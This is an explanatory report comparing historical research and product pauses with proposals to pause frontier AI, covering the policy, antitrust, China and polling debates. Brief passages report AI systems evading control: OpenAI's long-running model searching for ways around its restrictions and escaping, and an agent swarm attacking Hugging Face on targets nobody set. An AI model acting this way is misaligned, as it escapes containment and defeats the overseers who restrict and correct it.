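In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. On 26 July 1974, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment. The first might give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The second joined DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut, so an escaped strain might spread. No accident had happened, and the scientists acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

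The letter set a loose condition for ending the pause, which would last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. It also called for an international meeting early the next year, which gave the review an approximate date but did not promise that the experiments would resume then.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed on 27 February 1975 to restart most of the work after a seven-month pause. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sorted experiments into four levels of risk, each with its own precautions. At the lowest level, researchers had to wear laboratory coats and not eat or smoke at work. At the highest, they worked behind air locks, showered on the way out, and used weakened bacteria that could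 not grow outside the laboratory. Some of these bacteria did not exist yet. The most dangerous experiments, including those with toxin genes or highly dangerous germs, stayed on hold. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) published detailed guidelines in July 1976.

Scientists everywhere observed the recombinant DNA moratorium, according to Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*. Berg was not a neutral witness, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports the same. NIH's role as the main funder of the research probably helped. According to the library's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, that role gave NIH the resources and authority to set standards for laboratories.

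Commercial rivalry soon put the rules under strain. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the moratorium. Herbert Boyer, who had signed the letter, pursued commercial uses of the techniques, which led to the founding of Genentech in 1976. In the race to clone the insulin gene, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new rules. Those rules were much milder than the moratorium, which everyone had obeyed, but by then there was far more to gain from breaking them.

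The danger now looks like a false alarm. Berg counted hundreds of millions of experiments over 30 years with no documented harm to public health. Nobody could have known this in 1974, because the evidence had to come from the kind of work the scientists had stopped. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) quotes one participant, Philippe Kourilsky, who remembered the benefits and hazards as "locked up in concentric circles of ignorance". It also describes about five years of hearings, bills and lawsuits after the conference, so the political argument lasted much longer than the pause.

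Berg doubted that the Asilomar approach would work for later controversies, partly because economic self-interest often complicated them. That objection applies strongly to frontier AI, whose developers compete for enormous sums and don't depend on a public funder. Containing an AI model also differs from containing a weakened bacterium, because the model may search for a way out. OpenAI's model for long-running work often kept searching for ways around its restrictions.

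### Gain-of-function research, 2014–17

Gain-of-function research on viruses makes them more dangerous or more contagious to study how they might evolve. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on experiments that could help H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals. They didn't lift it until January 2013, so a pause can last many months past its planned end date.

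The US government imposed a broader pause on 17 October 2014, after a summer of accidents at federal laboratories. Dozens of workers may have been exposed to live anthrax, and staff had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. The White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that researchers could expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, or more contagious through the air, in mammals. It could only ask privately funded scientists to pause such work too. The pause stopped 21 NIH-funded projects, but NIH later let 10 of them continue.

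The pause would end once the federal government adopted a new policy. NIH commissioned a long study of the risks and benefits, which an advisory board used in making its recommendations in May 2016. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, after 38 months, when its parent department adopted a review process. The scientists could do little to end the pause sooner, because it depended on officials writing a policy rather than on the result of a safety test.

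The new process still left part of the burden on researchers, because a panel had to review the riskiest projects before the department decided whether to fund them. But few projects went to the panel, and critics complained that the definition of risky work was too narrow. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to again suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, at least until they had a stricter policy.

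The American government could enforce the 2014 pause fairly easily because it was paying for the work. It could withhold the next grant without sending inspectors or proving that anyone had broken a law. Frontier AI companies mostly raise their own money, so a regulator would need control over something else they can't do without, such as chips. The 2014 pause also didn't stop foreign laboratories without American funding.

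### Nuclear tests, 1958–61

Public alarm about radioactive fallout had made nuclear testing increasingly unpopular by 22 August 1958, when President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of talks on a test ban. The suspension depended on the Soviet Union also refraining from tests, and he would consider renewing it each year if the talks made progress on inspections. The talks opened in Geneva on 31 October. The United States and Britain stopped testing by the end of that month, and the Soviet Union stopped after two more tests in early November.

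Eisenhower let the American pledge not to test nuclear weapons expire at the end of 1959 and declared the country free to resume, promising to give notice first. Even so, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union tested for another 20 months. France, which had never joined the pause, exploded its first nuclear bomb in February 1960.

The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and tested a bomb on 1 September. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest man-made explosion ever. Preparations on that scale must have begun well before the announcement. The United States tested underground two weeks later but was not ready to test in the atmosphere until April 1962. The Soviet Union therefore gained a temporary advantage by preparing to restart, and a country might do the same during an AI pause by stockpiling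 chips and untested algorithms.

All three governments apparently held no full-scale tests for almost three years, though Los Alamos secretly ran about 35 experiments with tiny nuclear yields to check that its weapons could not go off by accident. American officials considered these too small to count as tests. Any AI pause would face similar arguments about small training runs and safety research.

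The negotiators in Geneva could not agree on how to detect small underground nuclear explosions or how many inspections to allow. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which other countries could detect from a distance, and left underground tests legal. A training run is more like an underground test, but even harder to detect because it produces no shock wave. The stakes also differ, because a single secret test would have improved a weapon that both superpowers already had in large numbers, whereas a secret AI project might produce a system that speeds up its own development.

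### Driverless cars, 2023 and 2026

On 2 October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The state's motor vehicle department wrote in its suspension order that Cruise had shown officials a video that ended at the first stop and had not disclosed that the car moved again (California DMV, 2023). The department learned of the second movement from another agency and received the longer video on 13 October.

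The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because of the dragging and partly because the omission had made it harder to judge whether the cars were safe. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date. Cruise could apply for reinstatement only after completing certain steps to the department's satisfaction. It could ask for a hearing, but the suspension would stay in force meanwhile. The company could still test cars with a safety driver, so it could gather evidence during the pause.

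Cruise never got its driverless permits back. It soon halted driverless operations across the country, its chief executive resigned in November, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise also faced high costs and strong competition. Still, a pause that lasts until approval can outlast a company's money or willingness to wait. That risk gives a developer a strong reason to cooperate, but also a reason to conceal an incident that might start a pause.

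Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, shows what can happen when a company ends a pause too soon. Waymo paused its freeway rides after some of its cars drove into construction zones in May 2026, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It filed a recall in June that described more than a dozen such incursions, and resumed the rides later in the year. On 5 November, three of its cars entered another closed construction area, on Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic.

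The department barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways on 11 November, six days after the first of the two November incidents, compared with 22 days in the Cruise case. A spokesperson cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said the earlier restrictions and fixes had not stopped the problem (KQED, *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026). Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). But it also stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets, where the order didn't apply.

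To end the ban, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The department has given no timetable. This exit condition is better than most of those for AI because it names the abilities the company must demonstrate, though it sets no threshold for reliability. The ban is also narrow, since Waymo's cars still carry passengers on city streets and the company can test on freeways with a specialist at the wheel.

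OpenAI's two pauses followed a similar pattern, with a fix in August and another escape in September. But driverless cars make their mistakes in public, one at a time, and drivers film them, so regulators can wait for minor incidents and learn from each. That would be reckless if the first serious incident might be a catastrophe. California also had a permit it could suspend, whereas the United States doesn't require one to train a frontier model.

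### Why some pauses held

| Pause | Who had to comply | Detecting a breach | Commercial stakes | Safety rules written during it | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 7 months | Biologists worldwide | Hard, except through colleagues and published results | Low, but rising | Yes | Most work restarted with precautions |
| Gain-of-function, 38 months | Federally funded laboratories | Fairly easy through grants | Low | Yes | New review process |
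| Nuclear tests, 34 months | Three governments | Easy in the atmosphere, hard for small tests underground | Almost none | No | Soviet Union resumed |
| Cruise, from October 2023 | One company | Easy | High | No, existing rules applied | None, because the business closed |
| Waymo, from November 2026 | One company | Easy | High | No, existing rules applied | Depends on the department's approval |

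Whether a pause holds seems to depend less on the number of participants than on whether someone controls something they need. The nuclear moratorium collapsed with only three participants, while the DNA moratorium held among scientists in many countries. NIH controlled grants and California controlled road permits, but nobody had comparable leverage over the Soviet Union. Four cases are too few to prove this pattern, and the DNA moratorium was also much shorter than the nuclear one.

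Commitments without inspectors worked best when cheating offered little reward. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) contrasts the convention, which governments organised, with Asilomar, which was organised by scientists. The convention was binding but had no inspectors, and Finke notes that Boris Yeltsin later admitted to a violation. Biologists had kept a voluntary promise without inspectors, but they had much less to gain by breaking it than a superpower did. Frontier AI companies and their governments are closer to the superpower's position.

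The two biological pauses ended in an orderly way because people used the time to write safety rules. The DNA scientists set an approximate date for their meeting at the start and finished in seven months, whereas the officials working on gain-of-function research had no firm deadline and took more than three years. An AI pause could follow the DNA scientists' example by setting a deadline for the review but no date for the restart, so that missing the deadline would not automatically let the work resume.

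## Who wants mandated pauses, who opposes them, and why?

When the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause in 2023, AI laboratories kept working. By the autumn of 2026, more than 1,000 of their employees had signed a letter about slowing down, the head of Anthropic was asking for limits on his own industry, and the main opposition came from the White House.

### A halt until somebody shows that AI is safe

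The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit whose researchers wrote the draft treaty against superintelligence, makes the most developed case for a long halt. Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, set out the reasoning in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers adjust billions of numbers until a model behaves well in training, rather than writing its aims directly, and nobody can tell from those numbers what it would pursue in very different circumstances. A system far more capable than people might therefore act on aims that nobody chose, and people could not correct it afterwards. Engineers usually learn from failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody would survive this one.

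The campaign group PauseAI calls on its website for "an international pause, enforced by a treaty", with China among the signatories. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* calls PauseAI the most extreme organisation of its kind, and notes that most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one. Critics who accuse the movement of wanting America to stop alone are therefore mostly attacking a position few people hold.

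MIRI and Amodei agree that a badly aligned superintelligence would be a disaster, but they disagree about whether studying today's models can prevent it. If the lessons from these models apply to much stronger systems, a year or two of extra study is valuable. If they don't, a short delay only postpones the disaster, and a halt has to last until researchers understand the problem in some other way.

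### A slower pace, or the option of a pause

In a July letter that Lifland and colleagues quote, the laboratory employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This is less than a halt, and someone can sign it without believing that a pause is necessary today. Governments would need years to build some of those tools, so it makes sense to begin before deciding whether to use them.

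Anthropic had taken a similar position in June, in *When AI builds itself*. According to the law firm Shumaker's *Anthropic's Call for a Global AI Pause*, the company wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, and called a worldwide slowdown "likely a good thing". It did not offer to stop alone. Several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and verifiable rules, and the United States and China would both have to take part. Nobody can currently meet those conditions, so the position allows Anthropic to continue development.

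By September, Amodei wanted to slow down without waiting for an international agreement. The attack on Hugging Face had worried him because the agents worked together on targets nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be between March and September 2027, sooner than Congress usually passes a major law.

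Amodei still rejects a full pause, but he added in November that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that safe development was impossible. He also argues that a leading company can raise safety standards at the others. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

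### The case against slowing down

President Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks it would give China an advantage, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). His administration rejects a general limit on the speed of development but not every restriction, since it ordered the only government halt of an American frontier model so far.

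David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March and now chairs the president's council of science advisers, has made the fullest argument against mandated pauses. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the two companies they are the frontier and can slow down whenever they like. The easiest way to avoid superintelligence, he wrote, was "for you to agree not to build it". He objected to the antitrust waiver they wanted from the government and to the approval process they wanted in place of product liability.

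Product liability makes a company pay for harm that its product causes. It has advantages over a pause, because officials don't have to predict the danger and harmless projects don't have to wait. The European Union will apply strict liability to stand-alone software from 9 December, so victims there won't have to prove that the developer was careless.

But liability applies only after harm has occurred, and only up to what the company can pay. A startup that caused $200 billion of damage would go bankrupt before it could fully compensate the victims. Liability is also a poor fit for models that companies use only internally, because they aren't sold as products. The two approaches can work together. Parekh notes that Amodei doesn't want compliance with safety rules to protect a company from lawsuits.

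Another problem with Sacks's advice to slow down voluntarily is that if the companies "agree" to stop, as he suggested, they may break the antitrust law that he refuses to waive.

### Rules that the companies don't write

Dave Karpf wants regulation but doesn't trust Amodei to design it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine, but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they become inconvenient. He compares embedded evaluators with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at Enron. He expects evaluators who earn far less than the engineers beside them to eventually apply for the engineers' jobs, and says that the money to pay them equally would come from people with a stake in the company. Like Gyges, he rejects the comparison with bank supervisors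 because they have the government behind them, so his argument supports a mandate more than it opposes one.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that changes in people and organisations will do more to determine how quickly AI has its effects. They take automated AI research seriously but don't assume it will end in superintelligence. They want institutional reform, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence. On this view, a year spent strengthening hospitals, banks and power companies against attack could be more useful than a one-year pause on new models.

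Resilience also helps against open models that are already public, which a pause can't recall. It helps less against a model that escapes its developer's control and is better at finding weaknesses than people are at repairing them. No amount of preparation would be enough if MIRI is right about superintelligence. Kapoor and colleagues' view, however, implies that a long pause would have serious drawbacks and address the smaller part of the problem.

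### Would China catch up?

Opponents of a pause usually say that China would use it to overtake the United States. The size of that risk depends on how far behind China is and how it keeps up. In June, Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). The lead may be larger, because Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly have internal models far more powerful than the ones they sell.

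The gap in computing power is wider. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's Horinger site, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest. A training run that took a month using all of Colossus 2 would take about 14 months at Horinger. That compares only two sites, but Astral Codex Ten uses a similar figure for the countries as a whole, a tenfold American advantage. It estimates that the concrete rules safety advocates had asked for would affect the race by only 1 or 2 per cent, though this doesn't cover a halt to training.

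Testifying to senators for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China catches up with the United States. Stanton reports that Amodei would therefore combine regulation at home with strict limits on chip exports, a block on China's remote use of data centres, better security for model weights and a crackdown on distillation. Tighter controls let the United States slow down for longer without losing its lead.

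Chinese developers also learn from American models. According to the website Tokenfeed, Anthropic in February accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. These figures don't measure how much the companies' models improved as a result.

Lifland and colleagues argue that if copying matters a great deal, an American pause would slow China too. Anyone who says China advances mainly by copying therefore can't assume it would keep its pace during a pause. In Gan's two-country model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up once the leader stops, so the two would be about level after a one-year pause. If the lag were nine months and the same ratio held, the follower would need 18 months and would still be behind when the one-year pause ended.

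A waiting period is much less risky. By the earlier calculations, a 60-day wait would slow progress by about 10 per cent if the newest model makes research 20 per cent faster. The United States would lose 1.2 months of its lead each year, so a six-month lead would last five years. On the harsher assumption that a 90-day wait cuts progress by a third, the same lead would last 18 months. Both estimates probably overstate the loss, because they assume that Chinese developers would keep up their present speed with less to copy.

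A release hold might even widen the gap, since nobody can distil a model they can't use. The China objection is therefore strong against a long American halt with no agreement and fairly weak against short pauses and waiting periods. MIRI and PauseAI would answer the objection to a long halt with a treaty, which depends on each country being able to check that the other is complying.

The objection also has a commercial history. AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that since the mid-2010s actors with mainly industry motives have used talk of an arms race with China to resist regulation, including a federal privacy law and antitrust reforms. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the defence contracts that followed for companies such as Scale, which received $249 million in 2022. A self-serving argument can still be correct, but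 this history is a good reason to ask for numbers that support it.

### Do the leading firms gain from a pause?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes its own regulation to serve its interests. Sacks has accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda" that would ban cheaper open-source models, and an analyst quoted by Shumaker asked whether the company wanted to "freeze the status quo". Whether a pause would do that depends largely on where its threshold is set.

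Suppose three developers have trained their best models with 10²⁷, 3 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A new rule limits the size of future training runs, but they may keep selling their existing models.

| Limit on new runs | Leader | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Can't train anything larger | Can grow 3.3-fold | Can grow 20-fold |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Can't match its own best model | Can't match its own best model | Can grow 2-fold |
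| 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Can't match its own best model | Can't match its own best model | Can't train anything larger |

A limit on training computation hurts the leader if it is set at the frontier, because everyone else can catch up, but protects the leader if it is set far below. In the second case, the leader keeps a model trained with 20 times as much computation as anything the third developer may build, though better algorithms would gradually reduce that protection. The strictest proposals would therefore do most to preserve the leaders' market share, although MIRI's researchers did not design their treaty for that purpose. The all-customer pause that Lifland and colleagues suggest would even give the leader more chips to serve customers.

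If companies must produce a safety case before they resume development, the one with the most safety staff will probably restart first. Fixed costs also favour large companies. Evaluations and security costing $50 million a year would take 0.1 per cent of revenue from a company with sales of $50 billion, but 10 per cent from one with sales of $500 million. This is a good reason to exempt small developers, as most of the proposed laws do. Chipmakers also have an interest in how a pause is designed. Parekh points out that a limit on computing power would directly reduce demand for chips, whereas a capability threshold would not.

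The best evidence for the charge of capture is a draft bill that Anthropic privately gave to members of Congress and Politico published in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), officials could stop a company from releasing or using a model only when they could show a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that the FRONTIER Act calls catastrophic. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Laboratories could pay their own evaluators, and the bill would override some state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are now.

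*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after a backlash from safety advocates. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, said the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted, partly because the ideas about pacing were new. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what is in it. On 30 November, 45 days after the leak, Amodei publicly asked for a much broader power that would also cover training. It is hard to know whether Anthropic had changed its mind or was responding to the criticism, but lawmakers should probably judge the company by the text it sends them.

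### What a pause costs the leaders

Anthropic says it has delayed its own next model, which a company that only wanted to protect its position would not usually do. Amodei writes that his company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. He is not a neutral source, and it is hard for outsiders to check how much the company gave up.

Selling shares to the public adds to the pressure not to pause. Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing around 1 June, days before it published its paper about a pause. Private investors valued the company at about $965 billion at the time. Karpf notes that Amodei's worries have not led him to delay the listing, and that the company has talked of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Investors who buy shares on such expectations won't welcome a year without a stronger model.

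Shareholders may have little power to object, however. Fortune reported that, according to the October filing, a trust whose members may not directly hold the company's shares elects most of the board, and the founders control 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else. Shareholders could not vote to end a pause, but they could sell. If that lowered the share price, raising money for chips would become more expensive and employees who own shares would lose wealth. Executives in that position have a reason to prefer a mandate, because it would spare them having to justify the decision and would stop their competitors too.

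### The antitrust problem

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that pauses alone makes no agreement, but if four companies agree to slow down together, customers can argue that they have limited what they sell, as factories might by agreeing to produce less. A customer who wins an antitrust case can recover three times the damage, so even a doubtful claim is a financial risk for the companies.

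In September, Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination on pacing would legally need government support, and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman replied that OpenAI would not wait for one. Within days, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies on the companies' public statements, including both of these. The subscribers say the alleged agreement harmed people who pay for the companies' products, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

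The case looks difficult to win. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, and executives publicly favouring the same policy does not obviously suggest one. The subscribers would also have to show what they lost, even though OpenAI released a new flagship model two months after they sued. But if the companies did agree to slow down, a good motive might not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Court rejected the idea that competition itself was the danger.

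The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts about agreements to slow the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would help. For example, the Justice Department could review a proposed agreement and say whether it intended to challenge it. One expert warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another said the best answer was to regulate AI directly. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks companies already have more room to cooperate on safety than the argument about a waiver suggests.

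The waiver has little political support. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, and the administration sees it as an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In July, Senators Banks and Schiff proposed a narrower exemption that would cover only the sharing of information about threats, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*.

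Companies that arrange a pause among themselves might break antitrust law. A mandated pause largely avoids this problem because companies that obey a federal law have not made an agreement with one another. They can also safely ask Congress for such a law together, since the courts have let competitors lobby jointly for a law, even one that would reduce competition, since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr* (1961).

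### What voters and employees think

Most Americans think that AI is developing too fast, but it is less clear how many want a pause. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults conducted in late September by the research centre AP-NORC. Asked about the speed of AI development in the United States, 64 per cent answered "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow", with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Majorities of both Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) chose "too fast". About eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China, which is the objection to a pause that carries most weight in the White House.

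Other polls give different figures because they asked about different things:

- **Speed:** half of voters said that AI was moving too fast in a September poll reported by Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*.
- **Slowing or stopping:** CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it.
- **Superintelligence:** more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, according to Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*.
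- **A particular bill:** 68 per cent of voters supported a bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar to pause AI and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026).

The last two results are hard to reconcile with the CBS poll unless many people distinguish superintelligence from AI in general. Support for a bill also depends heavily on how the pollster describes it. Someone who answers "too fast" may be thinking about jobs, which worried people in the AP-NORC poll about as much as human control did. A training halt would not affect the models employers already use.

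Doubts inside the laboratories seem to have grown since the July letter. On 24 November, Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. The report gives no numbers, so it is unclear how common either view is, but these employees know more about the unreleased models than almost anyone outside the companies.

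The employees were also discussing whether to keep future models internal. Anthropic answered that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and said the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

### After the November elections

After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that voters had shown they were unhappy about AI, and that some Republicans might now cooperate. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects President Trump to veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which would require many Republican votes.

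A general pause is therefore unlikely to become federal law soon, regardless of public opinion. A narrower bill has a better chance, particularly if it gives the government an emergency power, which the administration has already shown it wants. The president could also change his mind after a serious incident. Neither party has much of an advantage on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 per cent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of it, but only 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on the issue, while 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither.

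States can act without Congress. Parekh reports that candidates who promised tougher rules for data centres won governorships in states including Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Those rules mostly address local complaints, but if they delayed construction they would slow the growth of computing power, which few of the proposed pauses would do. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, while the administration has tried to curb state AI laws.
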